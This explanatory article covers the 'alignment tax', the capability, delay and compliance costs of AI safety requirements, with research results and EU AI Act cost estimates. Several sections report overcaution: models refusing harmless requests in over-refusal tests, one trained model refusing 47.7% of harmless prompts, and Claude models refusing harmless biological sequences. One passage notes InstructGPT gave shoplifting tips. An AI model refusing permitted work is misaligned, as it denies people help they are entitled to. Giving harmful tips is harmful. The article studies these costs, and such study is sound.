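# How Governments Have Treated the Capability Costs of AI Safety Requirements

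## What a safety requirement can cost an AI developer

AI safety requirements are conditions that a government sets, or that developers accept at its request, to lower the risk that an AI system causes harm. Some apply before release, such as a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Others govern how a model answers its users. Meeting these requirements can make a system less capable, delay its release, or make it more expensive to build and run. Since 2021, developers, officials and researchers have argued over how large these effects are and whether they justify weaker requirements.

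Much of that argument has taken place under four governments. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires companies to submit a safety assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. The European Union has had a general statute, the AI Act, in force since 2024. Its executive, the European Commission, oversees the largest models through an AI Office. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States tests models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has used the initials CAISSI since autumn 2026.

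### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability lost, or the extra time, computing or money needed, when an AI system is made safe, compared with building it without that work. The term can mislead because no government collects this tax, according to *Alignment Tax*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers.

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, brought the term "alignment tax" into use with a talk in San Francisco in August 2019. Wiktionary lists the talk as the first recorded use and quotes his definition, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano was comparing an AI that reliably tries to do what its user wants with one that is simply more competent, and he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had framed the idea in terms of time. He proposed,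 on a page now on the Alignment Forum, that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a project that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this mostly by analogy, for example with NASA, which wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

The alignment tax has two limiting cases. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making the system safe and has no reason to do otherwise. *What is an alignment tax* describes the opposite case, in which the safe version would take forever to develop, need infinite computing or be completely useless. A rule requiring safety would then amount to a ban. Every real dispute falls between these two cases, which is why the measured size of the tax matters so much to regulators.

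Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: finding the will to pay it and doing research to reduce it. Governments mostly work on the first, by making payment a condition of doing business. Commenting on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post in which Christiano published the slides, Rohin Shah observed that the tax applied only to alignment, meaning what a system is trying to do, and not to its competence. Governments also test for misuse by criminals and restrict what a chatbot may say, so in regulation the term has to cover safety work of every kind. LessWrong treats "safety tax" as another name for the whole tax, while some papers since 2025 have used it only for the reasoning accuracy that a model loses in safety training.

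### Capability, delay and compliance

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, the effort and expense of the alignment work, and the time needed to make a trained model fit for release. Leike was considering work that a company chooses to do. A slightly different division fits government requirements better, because a rule can cost a developer money without changing the model.

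*Capability cost* is the part of the alignment tax that takes the form of worse performance or refusals of useful requests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes them safer but slower. In chatbots, the usual form is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as one to explain how to "kill" a frozen program on a laptop.

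*Delay cost* is the value lost because a requirement makes a model or product reach users later. If a company finishes a coding assistant in March but has to wait until April for a tester's report, it loses a month of sales and its customers lose a month of use. The company may also lose the advantages of being first to market, though Askell and colleagues cautioned that these do not always exist. A company that enters second can learn from the leader's research and knows more about what regulators will want.

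*Compliance cost* is the money and staff time that a company spends on meeting a rule, whether or not the model changes. If two engineers and a lawyer spend six weeks writing a required safety assessment, their time is a compliance cost even though the model stays the same. Compliance cost overlaps with the alignment tax, but a company can incur either one without the other. For example, a company that trains its model to refuse bomb-making questions when no law requires it to do so incurs the alignment tax but no compliance cost.

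These problems need very different remedies, though people tend to group them under the complaint that regulation slows AI down. Hiring more testers shortens the queue for testing but doesn't reduce over-refusal, and a simpler form saves lawyers' time but doesn't make the model better at chemistry.

### Testing, filing and rules on refusals

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its public release. Testing delays the release and takes up the time of staff who prepare access for the examiners and answer their questions. It doesn't change the model itself, so capability is lost only if the developer responds to the findings in a way that reduces it, such as by retraining the model or putting a filter in front of it. The length of the delay depends on the rule and on the tester's resources, which vary widely. According to ABC News'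 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Filing here means China's procedure, in which a provider submits its safety assessment to the regulator before launch. The paperwork is certain to add compliance costs and likely to cause delay. Filing can also reduce the model's capability, because the assessment includes a test of whether the model refuses what it must and answers what it should.

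Rules on refusals directly govern a model's behaviour, so to comply a developer has to train the model differently or screen its inputs and outputs. Either method will block some harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Screening also has a running cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by an international group of experts, rates content filters as very effective against misuse but notes that they need extra computing. It also warns that cutting off users who appear malicious can hinder legitimate safety research.

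The baseline is hard to set for all three kinds of requirement because developers do some of this work anyway. In 2025, several added safeguards under their own policies because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. The cost of a rule is only what it adds to this voluntary work, so a company's estimate of its total safety spending will overstate the rule's cost.

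### A worked example

Consider an invented company. Its present model brings in $80 million a month. A better one is ready, which would bring in $100 million a month for twelve months, until a successor replaces it. Computing for users' answers costs $40 million a month with either model. Now a safety requirement has three effects on the new model:

- its release slips by 30 days, which is also the period in the US executive order of 2026 on pre-release review;
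- over-refusal rises by 1 percentage point, so the model turns away one more harmless request in every hundred;
- a filter adds 5% to the computing behind each answer.

The successor still arrives on its original date, which leaves eleven months of sales. The loss in dollars depends on what customers and competitors do.

| Effect of the requirement | Customers are patient | A rival launches during the delay |
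|---|---|---|
| 30 days' delay | $20 million | $130 million |
| 1 point more over-refusal | close to zero | $55 million |
| 5% more computing per answer | $22 million | $22 million |

If customers are patient, the company keeps selling the old model for a month and forgoes the $20 million difference. Users who meet a refusal rephrase the question and get an answer. The filter is the largest item, at $2 million a month for eleven months, or $22 million. In the other column, a rival takes a tenth of the new model's revenue for those eleven months, adding $110 million to the loss. The refusals fall mainly on security researchers, who supply 5% of revenue and cancel their subscriptions. The filter is now the smallest item, although the three engineering figures are the same in both columns.

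Even in the second column, the combined cost is less than the $207 million sum of the entries. A customer who has already left for the rival cannot also cancel over refusals, and each departure slightly reduces the computing bill.

The cost of a delay depends as much on the pace of progress as on the company's rivals. A month's wait would cost the company very little if its old model were nearly as good as the new one. If models lasted four months on the market instead of twelve, the same 30 days would use up a quarter of the product's life. A requirement that also delayed every later model would cost the company again with each generation, while one that ran during the next model's training might cost it only once.

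Researchers have looked for a common unit. Leike suggested converting lost performance into computing. If the safer model needs two attempts to match what the other does in one, the tax is 100%. By the same reasoning, needing four attempts on a tenth of all tasks would add 30%. Leike's post gives 40%, which includes the attempt that both models need. The conversion works where extra attempts restore accuracy. It is less useful for refusals, since a model that declines a request will often decline it again, and it does not account for delays.

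How many days of delay equal a percentage point depends on the kind of competition the developer faces. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished competition on performance, cost and date. If one AI system suddenly begins to improve itself at great speed, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. Performance and price decide the outcome if AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, and the date hardly matters. Two officials who agree on every figure in the example can therefore still disagree about whether 30 days is a serious loss.

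### Costs that every competitor bears

The largest cost in the table is the $130 million that the developer loses when a rival launches during the delay. Of that, $110 million goes to the rival, which gains only because it is free to launch. If the same 30-day delay applied to every company, most of the $110 million loss would disappear, and the delay would have much less effect on which company wins. The developer would still lose the other $20 million, and users would still wait a month for the better model.

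Economists make the same distinction about prices. According to the *Cost Pass Through Report* published by the UK government, a company in a perfectly competitive market cannot pass on any of a cost that it alone bears, because its customers would go elsewhere. When the whole industry bears the cost, some of it reaches customers as higher prices. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues estimated separately how much of each kind of cost an office-supplies chain passed on. AI is not a perfectly competitive market, but switching between models is easy. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company that bore it alone. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion launched with fewer restrictions and found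 more users, though Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways.

Askell and colleagues argued that if one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others have reason to follow, and they all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. In their view, drug companies, which also gain from speed, mostly avoid this because regulation and liability have raised the minimum safety standard for all of them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the mechanism. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, though they were playing a game rather than running a laboratory.

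Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared one laboratory slowing down alone with all of them slowing down together. In the model, three leading laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists if they race, and 69 months under a common rule. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Gan took the main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from another group's worked example. A shared cost also does not always favour safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), modelled a rise in the price of computing for evenly matched developers and found that it promotes safety only if performance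 scales up faster than safety does as spending grows.

A rule can bind every company in one country without binding their foreign competitors, so domestic companies share a burden that their rivals abroad escape. Askell and colleagues expected AI companies to relocate easily, in which case national rules might lead governments to compete for them. Whether foreign companies escape a rule depends on what triggers it. The EU and China attach their main requirements to offering a product in their markets, so the requirements also apply to foreign suppliers, although a domestic company with few customers abroad has less room to avoid them.

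Objections to safety rules have often been about how fast rivals are moving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and rejects a view common among American officials and AI companies, that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. The paper argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research on that question concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI. The national-security argument also assumes that only American developers are delayed, but Chinese developers, usually the rivals in question, must also satisfy a regulator before they launch.

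## Measurements of the alignment tax, 2021 to 2026

Nobody had measured Christiano's alignment tax until researchers began to give the same test to a language model with and without safety work. Anthropic, an American AI company, published one of the first such comparisons in December 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied a very light form of alignment, in which they placed 14 invented conversations before each test question. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Their models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size.

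On two tests of Python programming, the small models did markedly worse with the conversations in their prompts, presumably because the extra text interfered with the task, while the two largest models did better. On Lambada, in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the conversations. Changes in the formatting of the Lambada questions moved the scores by much more, so a drop this small is hard to distinguish from the effects of test design. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce capabilities.

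### Training on human feedback

Three months later, OpenAI published results for a stronger method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company turned GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own attempts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in further training, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

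InstructGPT followed instructions far better than GPT-3 but scored lower on several public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some pretraining data, the general text GPT-3 had learned from, into InstructGPT's training. The table gives scores for the largest model when each question came with a few solved examples. Each test has its own scale, and higher is better.

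| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery was less complete on some tests without solved examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in pretraining data raised it only to 15.2. Adding this data also doubled the length of this stage of training. OpenAI therefore reduced the loss of capability by using more computing, though training the final model with human feedback took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3.

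OpenAI's customers had little reason to mind the lower scores, because contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on the kinds of prompts those customers submitted. The drop in scores is also weak evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is made safe in the sense regulators mean, because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in training. InstructGPT, for example, offered tips when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

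Anthropic trained for harmlessness as well. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to hold two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers compared average scores on seven language tests before and after training on these choices.

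Bai and colleagues found that alignment training made small models less accurate on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions given without solved examples and did about as well as before on questions given with them, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus". The training also improved the programming of models that had already specialised in Python. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the capability of large models was an almost categorical no. They warned in a footnote that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions, a warning that applies to much of the later work.

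Their comparison makes safety training look better than it should, however. The baseline was a raw text predictor with no training in answering questions, so helpfulness training could raise the scores even if harmlessness training lowered them. Tests of this kind also miss most of the usefulness lost to refusals, because few of their questions give a model any reason to decline. Bai and colleagues did find a conflict between the two aims. A model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models trained on both kinds of data handled the conflict better.

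### The safety tax on reasoning models

By 2025, developers were competing to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and described how it had trained the model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked in *Safety Tax* whether a developer could make a trained reasoning model safe without damaging its reasoning.

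Huang and colleagues reduced DeepSeek's procedure to two stages. A developer first trains an ordinary chat model on worked solutions until it reasons at length, then trains it to refuse harmful requests. They skipped the first stage by downloading three finished reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They carried out the second stage through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and ran each model through 1,000 examples five times.

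The examples came from one of two datasets. The researchers compiled the first, DirectRefusal, by pairing every harmful request with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In the second, SafeChain, which other researchers had created, the model reasons at length about the request before it responds.

They measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used an automated moderator to count the harmful answers. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B as percentages.

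| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had added 23 points of accuracy and more than tripled the share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point loss on it is three questions. MATH500 has 500 questions, and the drop after DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance.

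For the other two models, the researchers reported only GPQA scores. DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 15.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples and their style was close to the smaller model's own, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, LIMO's score fell by 8.1 points and it gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

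SafeChain had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests they used. They acknowledged that their results might not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used for its safety stage. Their safety training was also very crude. It used a thousand refusals and no ordinary problems, although OpenAI had shown in 2022 that mixing in other data could prevent much of the damage.

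### A formula for the tax

Huang and colleagues gave the safety tax its name but no formula. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, supplied one. Let *J* be a model's average score on a set of harmless reasoning problems. Write θ₀ for the model's parameters before safety training and θ for its parameters afterwards. The safety tax *T* is then

*T* = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ)).

For s1.1-32B and DirectRefusal, *T* is 63.40 − 32.49, or 30.91 points. The formula sets the tax to zero if the score rises after safety training, so it does not count any alignment bonus. Averaging the tax over several models will therefore overstate the typical loss if some of them improved.

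The result also depends on which problems go into *J*. Safety training with SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by 4.2 points on MATH500 and by 10 on AIME 2024. Because *J* contains only reasoning problems, the formula doesn't count refusals to help with a harmless letter or history question, or the computing and time used for safety training.

### Attempts to reduce the tax

In February 2026, Xie, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that the damage came from a mismatch between the safety data and the model. Other models or people usually write the safety examples, so a model that imitates them learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. The researchers had the model restate each example in its own words, kept the original where the restatement was too long or commented on the task, and then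 fine-tuned as usual.

They tested this mainly on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the table above. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. The next table shows its average after the training, in per cent, and the remaining tax, in percentage points.

| Safety dataset | Original examples | Restated examples | Tax remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
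| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |

Xie and colleagues emphasised the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which was 30.2 points on DirectRefusal, 21.2 on R1-ACT and only 3.4 on STAR-1. The model still scored between 9 and 16 points lower than the untouched model. On the 32-billion-parameter version, ordinary fine-tuning with DirectRefusal reduced the average from 68.4% to 47.0%. With restated examples the average was 60.1%, a tax of 8.3 points.

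The evidence for a mismatch is suggestive. With 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the researchers increased the share of restated examples from none to all. The model's answers to mathematics problems also stayed closer to its earlier answers. But restating an example can change its length and content as well as its style, so style may not be the only cause.

Some of the lost points may reflect unusable answers rather than weaker reasoning. One of the four tests, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing would score roughly 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give a usable answer, for example because it refuses or runs out of space. The effect on a user is much the same, but a developer would look for a different fix.

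One variant had no tax by the formula. It used a less compute-intensive technique that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With restated DirectRefusal examples, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point, and its average on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. With the original examples, the same technique had almost no effect on reasoning or safety. The result covers only one model and one dataset, but it weakens the view that safety must come at the expense of reasoning.

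Sun and colleagues, mainly at Zhejiang University, replaced most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. Another AI model graded each response on whether the reasoning addressed the request's safety, whether any part of the response was harmful, whether the answer matched the reasoning, and whether the answer was useful. The same training also included mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems.

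At each step, the training program calculates one adjustment to the parameters that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. The two conflict when their inner product, written ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩, is negative. In that case the program replaces the safety adjustment with

*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ,

which removes the part that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. The protection is exact only for infinitely small steps. With real steps some loss can remain, and the researchers proved an upper limit on it that grows with the square of the step size.

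They reported that the method effectively eliminated the safety tax. Across five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the average score rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. It fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model, a tax of 0.7 points. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, lost six points on one programming test.

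These figures probably understate the tax, because practice on reasoning problems can offset the capability lost in safety training. A stricter baseline would be the same model after the practice but without the safety training. The special adjustment seems to explain only part of the result. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on the programming test.

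Refusals increased much more than reasoning fell. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests. Afterwards it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the training included harmless prompts for it to answer. The near-zero tax appears to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores are the same in both sets of results. The prompts in these tests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Even so, a developer who relied on the formula alone would miss most of the loss in capability.

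The amount of computation used in training varied just as widely. Huang and colleagues completed their DirectRefusal training in ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Sun and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The difference in model size accounts for much of the gap, but reinforcement learning also requires more computation, since the model generates many responses and a second model grades them.

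### Filters in deployed systems

AI companies also run filters alongside their models. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks what the user writes or what the model produces and blocks material it classifies as dangerous. The filter doesn't alter the model, so the formula gives a safety tax of zero unless the filter blocks the test questions.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) found that a pair of filters, one for inputs and one for outputs, added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. On real traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more in every thousand. An earlier prototype had refused far more often. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the filters were practical to deploy, though few outsiders could have measured refusals on its traffic.

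The hypothetical company in the previous section paid $22 million over eleven months for a filter that added 5% to its computing. A filter that added 23.7% would cost about $104 million over the same period, but refusals would rise by less than half the one percentage point assumed there.

An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to the experience of the users whom the filters affect most. Anthropic aimed these filters at chemical weapons, so a chemist could encounter them often while most other customers never noticed them.

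Anthropic began using such filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), which describes how the largest American developers screen their traffic. Developers then worked to make screening more efficient. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four of Anthropic's designs. In the most efficient, a simple probe reads the model's internal signals as it works, and larger filters examine the exchange only if the probe detects something suspicious. Anthropic judged the refusal rate acceptable based on the first week of real traffic.

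Google uses a similar arrangement. Its probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small general-purpose model, for further checking. *Exstill* puts the cost at about a fiftieth of that of having Flash read everything, with better results. The hardest part for Google was extending the probe from short inputs to long ones.

New safeguards can offset savings on existing ones. OpenAI now monitors its Astra model for signs of misalignment whenever outside customers have it use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. This monitoring is in addition to the filters against misuse. *Exstill* reports that the company has described the computing cost of the monitoring as significant.

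### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are not, like many of those in the widely used XSTest collection. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest prompt before safety training. It answered 49.8% of them after ordinary fine-tuning with DirectRefusal, 49.2% with STAR-1 and 81.2% with R1-ACT. The full version of R1-ACT also teaches the model to recognise a harmless request.

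Training on only ten examples from one of the datasets raised the model's average on the safety tests from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, but reduced the share of harmless prompts it answered to between 30% and 52%. Xie and colleagues concluded that the model could already identify harmful requests, and that the examples mostly trained it to respond accordingly. The models also learned stock phrases, which they repeated in reply to harmless questions.

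XSTest scores do not transfer well from one study to another. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, training on STAR-1 led to a mistaken refusal rate of 51%, compared with 19% for R1-ACT. Sun and colleagues found the opposite order with the same two datasets, 30% for STAR-1 and 39% for R1-ACT. The score evidently depends on the underlying model and the details of training, so a regulator could not approve a dataset or method based on one such test.

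Refusal rates also differ widely among commercial models, even those from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which three Claude models were asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many of the toxins (76.4%) but only about a sixth as many of the harmless sequences (6.6%). Haiku 4.5 refused nothing in either group.

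Screening sequences is a specialised task, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same models refuse ordinary users' requests. A model could refuse very few everyday requests and still refuse a large share of harmless questions near a forbidden subject. Companies and their critics could then each cite whichever accurate figure suited them.

### From laboratory results to regulation

None of these experiments measured the effect of a government rule. The researchers chose the safety data and how far to train the model toward safety, and these choices greatly affected the results. Training s1.1-32B on SafeChain halved its harmful answers and lowered its accuracy by 7 points, while training it on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 31 points. A regulator who demands almost perfect refusal may therefore cause a much larger loss of capability than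 one who tolerates some failures, although a better method could narrow the gap. The effect also depends on whether the rule limits mistaken refusals, as China's refusal test does. Without such a limit, a developer can easily comply by making the model refuse too much, which makes it less useful to users.

The same requirement is likely to affect developers differently. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a thousand refusals could lose a large part of the model's reasoning ability. A large laboratory can afford reinforcement learning, better data and probes inside the model, and its main cost would be computing. Filters protect only a model that runs on the developer's own service, so a company that publishes its model for anyone to download has to rely on training, where most of the measured losses occur.

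Most measurements of the safety tax come from models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. This limits how far the results extend, because Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that small models could lose capability where large ones gained it. The 671-billion-parameter experiment is closer to commercial practice, but it measured capability with only one test of general knowledge. The gains found in 2022 cannot simply be extrapolated either, because those models did not produce the long chains of reasoning that later safety training disrupted.

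Estimates of the tax also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 23.7% computing overhead came from a design that the company improved on within a year. The 30.9-point loss of reasoning accuracy that Huang and colleagues reported in March 2025 came from a method that researchers had substantially improved by February 2026. A government that uses two-year-old figures to assess a rule may overstate the tax from the safeguards then available and miss the tax from newer ones, such as OpenAI's monitoring.

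Anthropic developed its filters under its own safety policy, so a law that required the same filters would have added little to its computing bill. The law would still have affected competitors without such filters and limited Anthropic's freedom to remove its own later.

Delay and compliance costs are almost entirely absent from this research. Researchers who fine-tune an open model can record the loss of accuracy and the computing hours used, but they do not have to wait for an outside tester, prepare a filing or pay a lawyer. Governments that wanted figures for those costs had to get them from surveys, consultants' models and the companies.

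## The EU estimates the cost of its AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eight months before Anthropic published its first comparison of a model with and without safety work. The Commission had almost no measurements of lost capability, so it estimated compliance costs instead. It hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to work out how much staff time and outside help the new duties would take.

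The proposal banned a few practices and applied its main requirements only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Companies supplying these systems would have to check their training data, keep records, explain the system to its users, allow for human oversight, and show that the system was accurate and secure. Suppliers of most other systems would have few or no duties.

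### The price of one high-risk system

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the Standard Cost Model, a method European governments use to estimate the cost of new rules. They listed the tasks each duty would create, took the time for each task from a German government table, and multiplied it by €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication industry. They applied this method to an imaginary AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, a figure they based on guides from commercial websites. The table reworks their calculation.

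| Duty | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

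The last column adds up to 17.2% of €170,000, the source of the 17% figure. Of the €18,300 for extra staff and purchases, €12,800 pays for a fifth of a full-time employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for software. Labour makes up about four-fifths of the total, so the result depends heavily on the wage. Companies told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low. At €64 an hour, the same work would cost about €53,000, or 31% of the system's price.

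The 17% figure applies to a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice to reduce the cost by 36% by 2025, which leaves €18,629, or 11% of the price. They based the 36% figure on a ranking of industries by how much data each one used, not on observations of how companies tested their systems. They assumed that no industry could avoid more than half the cost and that the others would gradually catch up with the information technology industry.

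The Commission counted fewer costs. It left out accuracy and robustness because a competent company would have to make its product work anyway, and it treated human oversight as a cost to the customer. This left the supplier with €10,780 in costs. The Commission then made its own deduction for what companies already did, which brought its estimate to €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

| What the estimate includes | Cost per system | Share of €170,000 |
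|---|---|---|
| All five duties, with no existing practice | €29,277 | 17.2% |
| All five duties, less existing practice by 2025 | €18,629 | 11.0% |
| The supplier's three duties, with no existing practice | €10,780 | 6.3% |
| The supplier's three duties, less existing practice | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |

The Commission gave the last of these shares as 4 to 5%. It expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. On that basis, it estimated that the law would cost the whole economy €100 million to €500 million a year by 2025, plus about €100 million for checking that systems complied. Leaving out the cost of accuracy work is reasonable for companies that already test their products well, but the law would matter most for companies that do not, and they would bear that cost.

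None of these totals includes the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures a company follows to keep its products up to standard. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay a one-off €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take one product through assessment, then €71,400 a year to maintain the system. Most of these figures came from one expert on medical software at Philips, though six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey thought them the most realistic available.

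The researchers acknowledged that they had not priced the delay while a company waits for its certificate, which they called "a major opportunity cost".

The estimates also leave out lost capability, although businesses and other respondents had raised it when the Commission consulted them in 2020. Some argued that human oversight would slow systems that have to react at once, such as those that prevent accidents. Others said that requiring reproducible results would limit developers to very basic techniques. Renda and colleagues recorded these objections. Their cost tables mention possible redesigns to make a system explainable or its results reproducible, but give no cost for them.

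### From 17% to €31 billion

In July 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that it would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Tech Monitor described the center as part of a pro-industry American think tank.

The €31 billion matches the sum of five yearly estimates in the Commission's own study, which is €31.3 billion. To show what a law covering every AI system would cost, Renda and colleagues multiplied the €29,277 by the number of systems that Europe might buy each year. Assuming fast market growth, they got €2.7 billion for 2021, €3.8 billion for 2022, €5.5 billion for 2023, €7.9 billion for 2024 and €11.4 billion for 2025.

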